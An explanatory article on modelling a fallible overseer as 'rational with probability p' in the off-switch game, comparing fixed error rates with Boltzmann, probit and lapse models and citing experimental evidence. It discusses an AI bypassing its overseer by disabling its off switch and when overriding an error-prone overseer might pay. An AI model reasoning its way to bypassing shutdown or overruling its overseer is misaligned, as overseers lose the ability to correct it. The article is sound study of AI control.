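# Modelling a human overseer as rational with probability p

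## The overseer, the AI and the off-switch game

In research on controlling artificial intelligence (AI), an overseer is a person who can approve, correct or stop an AI system's proposed actions. A simple way to model an overseer's mistakes is to suppose that the overseer picks the better of two options with a fixed probability p and the worse one the rest of the time. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, called such a person p-rational. The off-switch game is a small model of when an AI would let a human stop it, and most of the theory about fallible overseers builds on it.

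Software developers face this situation many times a day. Claude Code, an Anthropic program that writes and runs code on a developer's computer, can show the developer a command and wait for permission before running it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so that figure alone does not show that users make mistakes. To test this, the company hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor, and partway through each session one request displayed a plainly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The exact rate deserves some caution, because the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result in support of replacing such requests with an automatic check. Even if the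 refusal rate were much higher, the person with the power to stop the machine may still approve a harmful action.

Whether an AI should wait for such a person depends on how often the person is right. If the person is never wrong, the AI should accept a refusal. If the person answers by tossing a coin, a refusal carries no information, and if the person is reliably wrong, a refusal would be a reason to go ahead. Calculating whether oversight helps, or what an AI can learn from a correction, therefore requires an assumption about human error. Analyses that do not mention human error usually assume that there is none.

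### Utility, belief and expected value

The calculation also needs a utility function to represent what the overseer wants. The function assigns every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the overseer prefers. In this literature, the overseer chooses rationally by picking the option with the highest utility, whether or not their preferences are wise.

An AI that works for the overseer will often not know these numbers. It represents its belief about an unknown number as a probability distribution, which gives the possible values and the probability of each. The expected utility of an option is the sum of its possible utilities, each multiplied by its probability. An AI that maximises expected utility chooses the option with the largest sum.

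Totals of this kind depend on the sizes of the numbers, so a ranking of outcomes is not enough. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey showed how to measure a person's degrees of belief and the strength of their desires from the bets they would accept. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed their theory of utility about twenty years later, and L. J. Savage published his own theory of decision in 1954. Nils-Eric Sahlin tells this history in his preamble to Ramsey (1990), *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a short manuscript note that bears fairly directly on the off-switch game.

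Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, can book an expensive hotel for Alice but does not know how much she would like it. As far as Rob can tell, the utility of booking is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, and the utility of not booking is 0. The expected utility of booking is therefore 10. If these are the only options, Rob maximises expected utility by booking, although there is a 40% chance that Alice would have preferred it not to.

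### The rules of the game

In the off-switch game, Rob can also ask. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues devised the game in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) in response to an old worry about machines with fixed goals. Even without a survival instinct, such a machine has a reason to protect itself from its off switch, because it cannot reach its goal once it is off. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In 2015, Nate Soares and others had tried to adjust an AI's goals so that it would accept shutdown. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result of that approach was an AI indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. They proposed instead to make the overseer's utility the AI's goal and to leave the AI unsure what that utility is.

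The game has two players, an AI (called the "robot" in the paper) and an overseer (the "human"). The AI is considering one action, such as booking a hotel or running a command on a developer's computer, and U is the action's utility to the overseer. The AI moves first and has three options. It can act at once and bypass the overseer, for example by disabling the off switch. It can switch itself off, which has utility 0, so U measures how much better or worse the action is than doing nothing. Or it can wait, which means announcing the action and letting the overseer either allow it or switch the AI off. An AI that waits defers to the overseer, because her decision binds it.

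| The AI's move | Payoff if the overseer chooses "off" | Payoff if the overseer chooses "go ahead" |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The overseer's choice makes a difference only in the first row. Both players receive the overseer's utility as their payoff, so neither can gain at the other's expense, but they differ in what they know. Wängberg and colleagues represent this difference with an opening move by "Nature", the game theorist's name for chance. Nature draws a value of U, which the overseer sees, but the AI has only a belief about which values are likely.

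Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the overseer cannot write down her utility function correctly, so she cannot just tell the AI the number. People who set objectives for complex systems usually have this problem. The overseer can recognise a bad proposal when she sees one, but she cannot list in advance everything that would make a proposal bad. She may tell the AI a good deal about her preferences before the game begins, but some uncertainty will remain.

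The rules make two simplifying assumptions, both noted by Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. The first is that asking the overseer takes none of her time or attention, since an action yields the same U with or without her approval. The second is that she knows everything the AI knows, which isn't true of a developer who has to judge an unfamiliar command.

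### An overseer who is never wrong

A perfectly rational overseer lets the action go ahead whenever U is zero or more and switches the AI off whenever U is negative. If Alice is perfectly rational in the hotel example, Rob expects her to approve with probability 0.6. When she approves, U lies between 0 and 60, with an average of 30. She refuses with probability 0.4, and the payoff is then 0. The expected utility of waiting is therefore 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18, compared with 10 for booking at once and 0 for doing nothing.

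Two quantities make the general pattern visible. Let G be the AI's expected gain from the cases in which its action is good: the probability of those cases times the average utility within them. Let L be its expected loss from the cases in which the action is bad, worked out in the same way and written as a positive number. For the hotel, G is 0.6 × 30 = 18 and L is 0.4 × 20 = 8. The AI's moves then have these expected values:

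- acting at once: G − L, because the good and the bad cases both go through;
- switching itself off: 0;
- waiting for a perfectly rational overseer: G, because she lets the good cases through and stops the bad ones.

G is at least G − L and at least 0, so waiting is never worse than either alternative. This is the first part of Theorem 1 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. The second part is that waiting is strictly better than both whenever the AI gives some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad, since G and L are then both above zero.

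The advantage, which the paper calls Δ, is the smaller of G and L. If the AI would otherwise have acted, waiting avoids the loss L. If it would otherwise have switched itself off, waiting adds the gain G. For Rob, who would have booked, Δ is 8.

The argument holds even when the AI has little doubt about what the overseer wants. Neth changes the example so that the utility of the booking lies between −10 and 90, with all values equally likely, which makes Rob 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel. Booking at once is now worth 40, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Waiting is still better, but its advantage has fallen from 8 to 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same tendency when they gave the AI a bell-shaped belief about U. Δ grew as the spread of the belief widened, shrank as its average moved away from zero in either direction, and approached zero as the AI approached certainty.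 An AI that is certain neither gains nor loses by deferring to a perfect overseer, because she would make the same choice it would.

The theorem holds for any belief about U. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, reached the same result for an AI whose belief comes from a machine-learning model of the overseer's choices. In their running example, the overseer chooses between risotto recipes with different amounts of butter.

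The theorem does require the overseer's decision to be linked to the merits of the action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the overseer with lightning. Suppose a random event lets the action through with a fixed probability r, whatever the value of U. Waiting is then worth r × (G − L), which lies between 0 and G − L and so cannot exceed the better of the two. If a coin toss decided on the hotel, Rob would expect 5 from waiting and 10 from booking. A machine that treated its overseer as a random event of this kind would never expect to gain by leaving the off switch working.

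### Why free information never hurts

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their reasoning as exactly analogous to an older theorem about the value of information. Graves recalls in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* that Savage and the statistician I. J. Good each proved that free information never has negative expected utility for someone who revises her beliefs by conditionalization, the standard rule of probability. Ramsey wrote a version in a note in the 1920s, decades before either of them.

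The proof depends on the order in which Rob adds expected utilities and chooses an action, as the hotel example shows. Booking contributes 18 to the expected utility from the cases in which Alice's answer is yes, and −8 from the cases in which it is no. Not booking contributes 0 from both. If Rob has to decide before hearing the answer, it must choose one action for all cases, so it adds first and then takes the larger total, which is 18 − 8 = 10 for booking rather than 0 for not booking. If Rob hears the answer first, it can choose the better action for each answer and then add, which gives 18 + 0 = 18. Choosing the best action in each case and then adding can never yield less than adding and then choosing. Skyrms proves the general theorem in the same way in *The Value of Knowledge*.

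"Free" here means that finding out changes nothing else that matters to the decision. Skyrms gives an example that fails this condition, from an Abbott and Costello film. Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, and he checks that it is dry by lighting it, which uses it up.

Neth identifies a gap in the analogy, however. Someone who gathers information may then do whatever seems best, while an AI that waits in the off-switch game has to do what the overseer decides. The gap makes no difference if the overseer is perfectly rational. When an Alice who is never wrong refuses the booking, Rob calculates that its average utility is −20, so Rob would leave the room unbooked even if it were free to overrule her. Obeying her and learning from her lead to the same action, so a theorem about learning can support a conclusion about obedience.

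When an overseer makes mistakes, deferring to her may not be the best way to serve her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the extreme case of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They think it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch, because it is clear what the car should do and a toddler pressing the button is little evidence that something is wrong with the driving. Most overseers fall between the toddler and the infallible Alice. They stop some good actions and let some bad ones through, and an AI that has committed itself to waiting must accept the result either way. For the Rob who was 90% sure, waiting was ahead by only half a point out of forty, even with an overseer who never erred. How often can she be wrong before the AI would serve her better by not asking?

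## What "rational with probability p" means

Answering that requires an exact definition of p. In Definition 3 of Wängberg and colleagues, a human H has a utility function u and chooses between two actions: s, which switches the AI off, and ¬s, which lets it go ahead. H is p-rational if the action H picks, written a_H, satisfies

a_H = argmax u(a) with probability p, where p lies between 0 and 1.

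Here "argmax u(a)" stands for the action with the highest utility. There are only two actions, so H picks the worse one with probability 1 − p. If Alice has p = 0.9, she has a 90% chance of approving a hotel she would like and a 90% chance of refusing one she would dislike. At p = 1 she is the perfectly rational overseer of the original theorem. At p = 0 she is anti-rational, meaning she always picks the worse option. At p = 1/2 she is equally likely to pick either option.

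The word "rational" refers only to the outcome of the choice, so it is safer to think of p as a success rate than as a measure of how well someone reasons. Wängberg and colleagues note that a person might choose badly because her preferences are inconsistent or because she cannot process the data in time, as in stock trading that takes milliseconds. Garber and colleagues study a human who reasons perfectly but lacks information that the AI has. She will still sometimes pick the worse option, so counting her mistakes would give her a p below 1.

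Experimental economists had used the same assumption years earlier. In 1994, David Harless and Colin Camerer assumed that a person comparing two gambles has a constant probability of naming the one she likes less, as Carbone and Hey (1999) explain in *Which Error Story is Best?* Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002) call such a mistake a "tremble" in *A microeconometric test of alternative stochastic theories of risky choice*. Game theorists use similar names for different ideas. In *Bounded Rationality and Correlated Equilibria* by Germano and Zuazo-Garin (2015), as in the older notions of common p-belief and p-rationalizability, p is a lower bound on how strongly players believe something, such as that the others are rational.

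### Answering at random

A person who isn't paying attention may answer at random, which differs from answering wrongly because a random answer is sometimes right. In the rational-or-random variant, the human chooses the best option with probability q and otherwise picks uniformly at random among all the options, including the best one.

To convert q into p, suppose that there are n options and that one of them is best. The human can arrive at it deliberately, with probability q, or by luck. Luck requires her to be choosing at random, which has probability 1 − q, and then to hit the best of n options, which has probability 1/n. Adding the two routes gives

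p = q + (1 − q)/n.

With two options, this becomes p = (1 + q)/2, or equivalently q = 2p − 1. An overseer who answers at random a fifth of the time has q = 0.8 and p = 0.9, because half of her random answers are right.

It is easy to confuse the two numbers when reading about reward learning, in which a program learns what people want from their judgments, often by asking them which of two outputs they prefer. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Paul Christiano and colleagues assumed in 2017 that a human labeller follows a standard model of choice in 90% of cases and otherwise decides completely at random. The 10% of random answers to a two-way question contain only 5% of wrong ones. If the labeller never erred in the remaining 90%, her p would be 0.95. (The standard model in question allows for some mistakes of its own, more of them when the options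 are close in value, so her actual p would be lower.)

The variant also cannot describe a human who does worse than chance. Even at q = 0 the human finds the best option with probability 1/n, so p is always at least 1/n, whereas Definition 3 allows any p down to zero. An overseer with p = 0.3 in a two-way choice would need q = −0.4, which is not a probability. She is wrong more often than if she guessed at random, so something must be making her favour the worse option. She might have misread which button means "allow", for example, or a persuasive description might have misled her.

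Definition 3 covers only the choice between s and ¬s. With three or more options, p alone would not determine which wrong option the human takes. Suppose Rob offers Alice three hotels, worth 60, 50 and −40 to her, and she picks the best with probability 0.8. If all her mistakes lead her to the hotel worth 50, her expected utility is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 58. If they all lead her to the hotel worth −40, it is 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 40 = 40. The rational-or-random variant spreads the mistakes evenly. Here q is 0.7, each wrong hotel has probability 0.1, and the expected utility is 49. Applying the 2017 model to three or more options therefore requires an added assumption about how mistakes are distributed, and this assumption can matter as much as p.

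### A slip or a type of person

In Definition 3, p is the probability that the human chooses well each time she decides. But Wängberg and colleagues introduce the definition by saying that the AI will believe the human to be rational with some probability p, which describes what the AI knows about her. Their formal version of the game fits this second reading, because Nature draws the action's utility and then the human's type, rational or not, and the AI sees neither draw. The human might then never err, even though the AI is unsure whether she is rational.

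For a single decision, it makes no difference which of these p stands for. Suppose Rob gives probability 0.8 to Alice always being right and 0.2 to her answering every question at random. The probability that her first answer is right is 0.8 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.9. If Rob instead knows that Alice errs independently at each decision and is right with probability p = 0.9, her first answer has the same chance of being right, so he has no reason to treat the two cases differently.

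They differ over several decisions. Suppose Rob finds out after each booking whether Alice's answer was right. A rational Alice answers correctly with probability 1, and a random Alice with probability 1/2, so by Bayes' rule each correct answer doubles the odds that she is rational. The odds start at 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1, and reach 32 to 1 after three correct answers.

| Correct answers so far | Odds that Alice is the rational type | Chance that her next answer is right (unknown type) | Chance that her next answer is right (fresh slips, p = 0.9) |
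|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 to 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 8 to 1 | 0.944 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 0.971 | 0.900 |
| 3 | 32 to 1 | 0.985 | 0.900 |

A wrong answer has a more drastic effect. It proves that Alice is not the rational type, and the chance that her next answer is right drops to one half. If she only slips now and then, the same mistake changes nothing, because Rob already expected one in ten. (A Rob who did not know her rate of slips would revise his estimate of it as the answers came in, but one mistake would not normally settle the matter.)

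Mistakes also cluster if they come from a type of person. The chance that Alice gives three wrong answers in a row is 0.2 × 1/8 = 0.025 if her type is unknown, and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 if she errs independently each time. Asking the same person three times is therefore a much weaker safeguard in the first case, although a record of first answers from many people would look the same in both cases.

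Anthropic's test, with one dangerous command per tester, is a record of that sort. The 13.6% who refused might do so every time and the others never, or every tester might have had a 13.6% chance of noticing. One answer per person is not enough to tell which is true, and a company would want to know when deciding whether to train its reviewers or replace some of them.

### Mistakes as the opposite goal

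Wängberg and colleagues introduced types because standard game theory deals with players who maximise a utility function, and an overseer who sometimes picks the worse option does not appear to be maximising anything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had avoided this problem by giving the human a fixed rule that sets her probability of approval for each value of U. Wängberg and colleagues object that this does not fully treat her as a player.

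According to the paper's Proposition 4, a p-rational human who chooses between two actions is equivalent to a rational agent who has the utility function u with probability p and −u with probability 1 − p. When there are only two actions, the one that is not the best must be the worst. The worst action according to u is the best according to −u, because changing the sign of every utility reverses their order.

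In the hotel example, suppose the booking is worth 30 to Alice and staying at home is worth 0. With probability p she compares 30 with 0 and approves, and with probability 1 − p she compares −30 with 0 and refuses. If the booking is instead worth −20, she mistakenly approves it with probability 1 − p, because the sign change makes it look like a gain of 20. In both cases she does what is best according to the utility function she has at that moment, but she errs exactly as often as the definition requires.

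This allows the use of ordinary game theory. Replacing uncertainty about the other player with a draw by Nature is a standard device called the Harsanyi transformation, after the economist John Harsanyi. Wängberg and colleagues use it for both the value of U and the type of human. They can merge all the good actions into one case and all the bad actions into another, because both types of human consider only whether U is positive or negative. This leaves four small games, one for each combination of a good or bad action with a rational or anti-rational overseer. The AI has no conflict with the rational overseer, but its games against the anti-rational overseer are zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains the other loses. Each game can be solved by finding a Nash equilibrium, a pair of moves where neither player would gain by changing only their own. The paper's main theorem averages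 over the four games to get the value of waiting.

Rob does not need this construction to work out the best move. Rob could also multiply each value of U by the probability that Alice approves the booking at that value and add up the results, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do. The proposition is useful mainly because it places a fallible overseer in a framework that game theorists already know how to extend. But it does not apply to menus of three or more options. An Alice with utility −u would always choose the hotel worth −40, whereas a real Alice who makes a mistake may well choose the one worth 50. Representing her would require more types, including one who ranks the hotel worth 50 first.

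Benavoli and colleagues object to modelling a person who errs as someone who minimises her own utility, which they call "counterintuitive". People make mistakes because they have little time, limited ability to calculate, or trouble telling similar options apart. Benavoli and colleagues therefore add random noise to the utility of each option and let the human choose whichever looks better, so she errs less often when the difference in utility is large.

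Their model is a more believable description of what goes on in people's heads. But Proposition 4 concerns behaviour and requires no particular motive, so Alice need not want a miserable holiday. If she presses the wrong button one time in ten, she approves and refuses with the same probabilities as someone who tries to harm herself one time in ten. Rob's payoff depends only on whether she approves, so in a single round of the game he can treat the two alike.

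That defence weakens if the game continues and Alice keeps the type Nature first gave her. Suppose Rob gives probability 0.9 to a rational Alice and 0.1 to an anti-rational one. Her first answer is right with probability 0.9, as before, but one wrong answer now proves that she is always wrong, so Rob should take her next refusal as a reason to book. A sensible assistant would not conclude that from one mistake. The equivalence holds only if Nature draws a new utility function for Alice before every decision, which is a roundabout way of describing slips.

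The objection is strongest in the setting that Benavoli and colleagues study, where the AI first learns the human's tastes from her earlier choices. They complain that the AI in the 2017 game never does this. If it did, and if the cook in their risotto example always minimised her own utility, the AI would conclude from her choices that she loves the recipes she hates.

### How general the model is

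Wängberg and colleagues claim that p-rationality is "a general model of irrationality", because every kind of irrationality amounts to some probability of making a suboptimal choice. For one choice between two options, this is true almost by definition. Suppose Alice superstitiously refuses any room on the thirteenth floor. When she is offered one she would have enjoyed, her probability of choosing correctly is 0, so her p is 0 in that case. Panic, boredom or bribery would also leave her with some probability of choosing correctly, and that would be her p.

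p is defined only if one of the two options is better than the other. Wängberg and colleagues cite the economist Maurice Allais on inconsistent preferences as a source of error. But if a person's preferences are inconsistent enough, no utility function represents them, and nothing determines which of her choices are mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues discuss a related difficulty they call incomparability. A person may judge options by several utility functions at once, say comfort and cost. If one hotel is more comfortable and the other is cheaper, and she has no way of weighing comfort against cost, neither choice is an error and p is undefined.

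A bigger gap is that the argument for generality supports only the claim that the overseer has some probability of being right in each case, not that she has the same probability in every case. If p can depend on the case, the model can reproduce any rule for approving or refusing actions, because p is then the probability that she approves the action if it is good, or refuses it if it is bad. Wängberg and colleagues let p take two values, one when U is positive or zero and another when U is negative.

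Anthropic's figures suggest that the model needs at least this much freedom. If the testers' refusal rate were their p for all commands, they would approve 13.6% of the good ones and 86.4% of the bad ones. Their overall approval rate could then not exceed 86.4% for any mixture of good and bad commands, well short of the 97% among actual users. The testers and the users were different people, so the comparison proves nothing about any individual. But reviewers who approve nearly everything are familiar, and a single p cannot describe them, whereas a high p for good commands and a low p for bad ones can.

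Even two values of p, one for good actions and one for bad, can be too few. Wängberg and colleagues hold that five numbers are enough to analyse the game: the probability that the action is good, the average utility of good actions and of bad ones, and the two values of p. Suppose that good hotels are worth either 10 or 50 to Alice, with equal probability, and that she always recognises those worth 50 but recognises those worth 10 only half the time. Her average p for good hotels is 0.75 and their average utility is 30, and multiplying these gives 22.5. The true expected gain from asking her about a good hotel is half of 0.5 × 10 plus half of 1 × 50, which is 27.5. The product is too low because she recognises the more valuable hotels more reliably. The five numbers suffice only if her chance of being right is unrelated to utility among the good actions, and likewise among the bad ones.

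Allowing a separate p for every case would repair the calculation, but the model would then fit any behaviour, and nothing Rob learned about Alice's judgment of hotels would help him predict her judgment of flights. With a constant p, the model makes predictions that can turn out to be wrong. Carbone and Hey make much the same point about the economists' version. They write that the error rate could differ between people or between classes of question, but that some constancy is necessary if the assumption is to keep its spirit.

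Carbone and Hey also tested how well a constant error rate fits people's choices. They used data from an earlier experiment in which 80 people answered 100 questions about which of two gambles they preferred, then answered them all again several days later. Each person knew that one of their chosen gambles would be played for real money. Carbone and Hey fitted the constant rate to each person separately and compared it with an account in which people misjudge the values of the gambles by a random amount. They could not observe anyone's true preferences, so they repeated the comparison under nine theories of what people want from a gamble. The constant rate fitted better for many participants and the other account for many others, and Carbone and Hey concluded that looking for one account to cover everybody would be seriously misleading.

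## How a fixed error rate differs from other models of noisy choice

The rival account that Carbone and Hey tested belongs to a family of models in which people err because they misjudge how good their options are. A small misjudgment can reverse the order of two nearly equal options, but only a large one can make a terrible option look better than a good one. People in these models therefore err less often when more is at stake. With a fixed p, however, Alice is as likely to approve a hotel she would hate as one she would mildly dislike.

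### Three rules that depend on the stakes

Let d be the stakes of a choice between two options, meaning the absolute difference between their utilities. In the off-switch game, doing nothing has utility 0, so d is |U|.

Under the Boltzmann rule, which economists call the logit rule, a person picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(utility/β). With two options, she picks the better one with probability

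1 / (1 + exp(−d/β)).

β measures how noisy she is. As β shrinks towards zero she stops making mistakes, and as it grows without limit her choice approaches a coin toss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this rule for their fallible overseer, whom they call noisily rational and describe as occasionally making mistakes in "unimportant" situations. They chose it as a very simple kind of error and acknowledged that real human decisions are complex and hard to model. Wängberg and colleagues object that the rule is often not a natural assumption, which is one reason they give for their more general treatment.

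Benavoli and colleagues use the normal-noise rule, or probit rule, in their version of the game. The person judges the difference d between the options with a random error that follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. She is right with probability Φ(d/σ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If σ is about 1.7 times β, the results are close to those of the Boltzmann rule.

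Benavoli and colleagues also describe a person with a limit of discernibility, who always picks the better option if the difference between the two exceeds that limit. If it doesn't, she cannot tell the options apart and regards both as acceptable. An overseer in the off-switch game still has to press one button, so we can assume she tosses a coin then.

The table gives the probability that each kind of person chooses correctly.

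| Stakes (d) | Boltzmann, β = 1 | Normal noise, σ = 1.7 | Discernibility limit of 2 | Fixed p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 52.3% | 50% | 90% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 72.2% | 50% | 90% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 100% | 90% |

The person with a fixed p is the most reliable of the four when little is at stake and the least reliable when a lot is. The Boltzmann person becomes more reliable than her once the stakes, d, exceed about 2.2β, where the odds of a correct choice, exp(d/β), reach 9 to 1.

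Rob needs more information to use the stakes-dependent rules. Rob can predict Alice's answer from a fixed p by knowing only which option she would prefer. Predicting it from β or σ also requires knowing how much she would prefer that option, on the same scale as the noise. Doubling every utility doesn't change a p-rational Alice's choice probabilities, but it has the same effect on a Boltzmann Alice as halving β.

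### The expected cost of a mistake

The overseer loses d when she chooses wrongly, so her expected loss on a decision is d times her probability of error. For a p-rational overseer this is (1 − p) × d, which grows in proportion to d without limit.

For a Boltzmann overseer, the expected loss is d / (1 + exp(d/β)). Raising the stakes makes each mistake more expensive but also rarer, and above a certain point the second effect wins. To find that point, write x for d/β, which turns the expected loss into

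β × x / (1 + exp(x)).

The fraction is largest where its derivative is zero, which happens when exp(x) × (x − 1) = 1, or x ≈ 1.28. At that point 1 + exp(x) equals x/(x − 1), so the fraction equals x − 1, or about 0.28. A Boltzmann overseer's expected loss on any one decision is therefore at most about 0.28β. It reaches this maximum at stakes of 1.28β, where she is right 78% of the time. The expected loss is also capped under the other two rules, at about 0.17σ for normal noise and at half the limit of discernibility for someone who guesses below it.

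The difference matters most for rare, grave decisions. Consider a developer who reviews 1,000 commands, where a mistake loses 1 on each of the first 999 and 10,000 on the last, which would delete the company's database. With p = 0.9, the developer has an expected loss of about 100 on the ordinary commands and 1,000 on the last one. A Boltzmann developer with β = 1 has an expected loss of about 269 on the ordinary commands and practically zero on the last one. Her total expected loss is about a quarter of the first developer's, although she is wrong more than twice as often.

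A company trying to find out which of these developers it employed would mostly have records of ordinary decisions. Suppose that in these records a reviewer is right 90% of the time at stakes of 1. If her error rate is fixed, she will still be wrong 10% of the time at stakes of 10. If she follows the Boltzmann rule, β must be about 0.46, and her error rate at stakes of 10 is 1/(1 + 9¹⁰), or about one in 3.5 billion. Both models fit the records equally well, so the estimate of her reliability at high stakes depends almost entirely on the choice of model.

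Neither prediction is easy to believe. In Anthropic's test, 86.4% of the testers approved a plainly dangerous command. A Boltzmann overseer approves a harmful action at most half the time, whatever the value of β, because with unlimited noise she chooses at random. The result could still fit the Boltzmann rule if the testers had something to gain by approving, such as finishing a paid session sooner. But then their utilities would differ from those of a developer with a project to protect.

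### Trembles and lapses

Fixed error rates came into game theory in 1975, when the economist Reinhard Selten introduced the "trembling hand". Some Nash equilibria depend on a threat that the player making it would regret carrying out. They count as equilibria only because the other player gives in, so the threat is never carried out. Selten supposed that at every decision, a player's rationality has a small probability of breaking down, leading the player to make some other move. Every situation in the game then arises with some probability, so players need a sensible plan for each one. Selten let the probability of error shrink towards zero and kept only the equilibria that survived. He used trembles to work out what perfectly rational players would do, and made no claim about how often real people make mistakes.

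Experimenters needed an error rate because a single contradictory answer refutes a theory of choice that allows for no mistakes. According to *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories* (Camerer and Harless, 1994), formal tests usually counted the answers consistent with a theory and ignored any pattern in the others. To see why the pattern matters, suppose a theory implies that anyone who prefers the safe gamble in one question also prefers it in another. If people err 10% of the time, someone who truly prefers the safe gambles answers safe–safe with probability 81%, safe–risky with probability 9%, risky–safe with probability 9% and risky–risky with probability 1%. Someone who truly prefers the risky gambles also has a 9% chance of giving each of the mixed answers. The two mixed answers should therefore be about equally common, whatever proportion of people prefer the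 safe gambles. If 30 people in 100 answer safe–risky and only 5 answer risky–safe, a constant error rate cannot explain the difference, which is evidence against the theory.

Camerer and Harless used this kind of information from 23 data sets to estimate the error rate and the mixture of preferences by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that would make the observed answers most probable. They assumed a constant error rate in order to compare theories of preference, so their results do not test whether people err at a constant rate.

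In psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on physical stimuli, researchers combine a fixed error rate with one that depends on the stimulus. An observer might have to report which of two displays contains a faint pattern. She guesses when the contrast is very low and does better as it rises, but she may still blink and miss a pattern that anyone could see. Researchers call this a lapse. Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function I* (2001), write the probability of a correct answer at stimulus strength x as

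γ + (1 − γ − λ) × F(x).

Here γ is the success rate from guessing, which is 0.5 with two alternatives, and F(x) rises from 0 to 1 as the stimulus gets stronger. The lapse rate λ is the share of answers that are still wrong however strong the stimulus is. With two alternatives, an observer who misses the stimulus and guesses will be right half the time, so a λ of 1% implies that she misses 2% of the stimuli.

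Wichmann and Hill show how much a single lapse can distort a fit that leaves out the lapse rate, λ. In their example, an observer completes six blocks of 50 trials. In the block with the strongest stimulus, she answers the first 49 trials correctly, then blinks on the last one and guesses wrong, so her score drops from 100% to 98%. If the researcher fixes λ at zero, the fitted slope, which measures how quickly her performance improves as the stimulus gets stronger, falls from 1.045 to 0.560. An observer who never lapses would almost never miss such an easy trial, so the fitting program can account for the error only by treating her as less sensitive throughout. If λ is free to vary, the program estimates it at 0.014 and the slope barely changes, at 1.062.

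An AI that modelled its overseer by the Boltzmann rule alone could misinterpret an accidental choice. If she once approved something disastrous by pressing the wrong button, the AI would have to conclude that her judgment was far noisier, or the disaster less bad for her, than it had thought. If the model also allowed for an occasional lapse, the AI could attribute the approval to that instead.

A lapse rate also raises the expected loss from grave decisions. Suppose the Boltzmann developer with β = 1 answers 2% of the commands at random without looking at them. Her error rate on the database command is then 1% instead of practically zero, and her expected loss on it is 100. With any lapse rate above zero, her expected loss eventually grows in proportion to the stakes, as it does for a p-rational overseer. Her expected loss on the gravest decisions therefore depends mainly on her lapse rate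 and hardly on β.

The lapse rate λ is low in psychophysics experiments. Wichmann and Hill restrict it to at most 6% and advise that an observer whose true lapse rate is higher needs to be encouraged more or possibly replaced. The limit reflects what they expect of careful observers in a short task, and someone who approves software commands all day may well lapse more often.

### Tests on people's choices

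Carbone and Hey's comparison depends on how the two models penalise a wrong prediction. With a constant error rate, the best estimate of that rate is the fraction of a person's answers that the preference theory predicts wrongly, and a mistake about two nearly equal gambles counts as much as one about two very different gambles. With random misjudgments, which Carbone and Hey call white noise, reversing a strong preference counts much more heavily than reversing a weak one. The constant rate therefore tends to fit better when a person makes occasional flagrant mistakes, and white noise tends to fit better when the mistakes are mostly close calls.

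Carbone and Hey fitted 4,320 models, using data from each session separately and from both together. After they penalised theories with more adjustable parameters, the constant rate generally did better when they combined it with a suitable theory of preference. A theory in which people distort the probabilities of the prizes did especially well with it. But results varied widely between individuals. In the first session, eight of the nine best-fitting models for one participant used the constant rate, compared with only one of the nine for another. Carbone and Hey may have slightly understated the constant rate's success, because they could not be sure that their search procedure had always found its best fit.

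A person may make both kinds of error. Loomes and colleagues allowed for this when they analysed the choices of two groups of 46 people, each of whom answered 90 questions about pairs of gambles. They considered white noise, trembles and a third source of variation, random preference. Under random preference, people's tastes change slightly from moment to moment, and each answer is correct according to the taste of that moment. The best-fitting model combined random preference with a tremble. Trembles became less frequent as the participants gained experience, which suggests that an overseer's p could also change with practice.

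The researchers could tell these sources apart partly because some choices are easy even though little depends on them. For example, when two gambles have the same prizes but one offers a slightly better chance of the larger prize, anyone who likes money should prefer that one, and most people see this at once. But the two gambles are worth nearly the same, so white noise would produce many more mistakes than people usually make in experiments. Under random preference, nobody would choose the worse gamble, because no reasonable taste favours it. A small tremble can account for the few people who do.

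This finding is also a problem for the Boltzmann rule. Suppose a website offers Alice the same hotel room at two prices that differ by one euro, which is worth 0.1 to her. With β = 1, she would pick the more expensive offer 47.5% of the time, which is absurd. Her error rate seems to depend on how hard the options are to compare, which can differ from how much is at stake. Conversely, a developer might misjudge a command with grave consequences more often than a trivial one if the grave command is long and hard to read.

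However, the experiments provide little evidence about disasters. The participants played for sums that a research budget could cover, so the results do not show what happens to the error rate when the stakes are a thousand times larger. They do make it unlikely that either a fixed error rate or utility-dependent noise is an adequate model by itself.

### Adding a near-duplicate option

The rules also differ when the overseer has more than two options, especially if some of them are almost the same. Suppose Alice can stay at home, which is worth 0 to her, or book a hotel room worth −2. A Boltzmann Alice with β = 1 books the room by mistake 11.9% of the time. If Rob instead lists five nearly identical rooms in the same hotel, each worth −2, she books one of them 40.4% of the time, although he has offered her nothing new. With enough copies, the probability would approach 100%.

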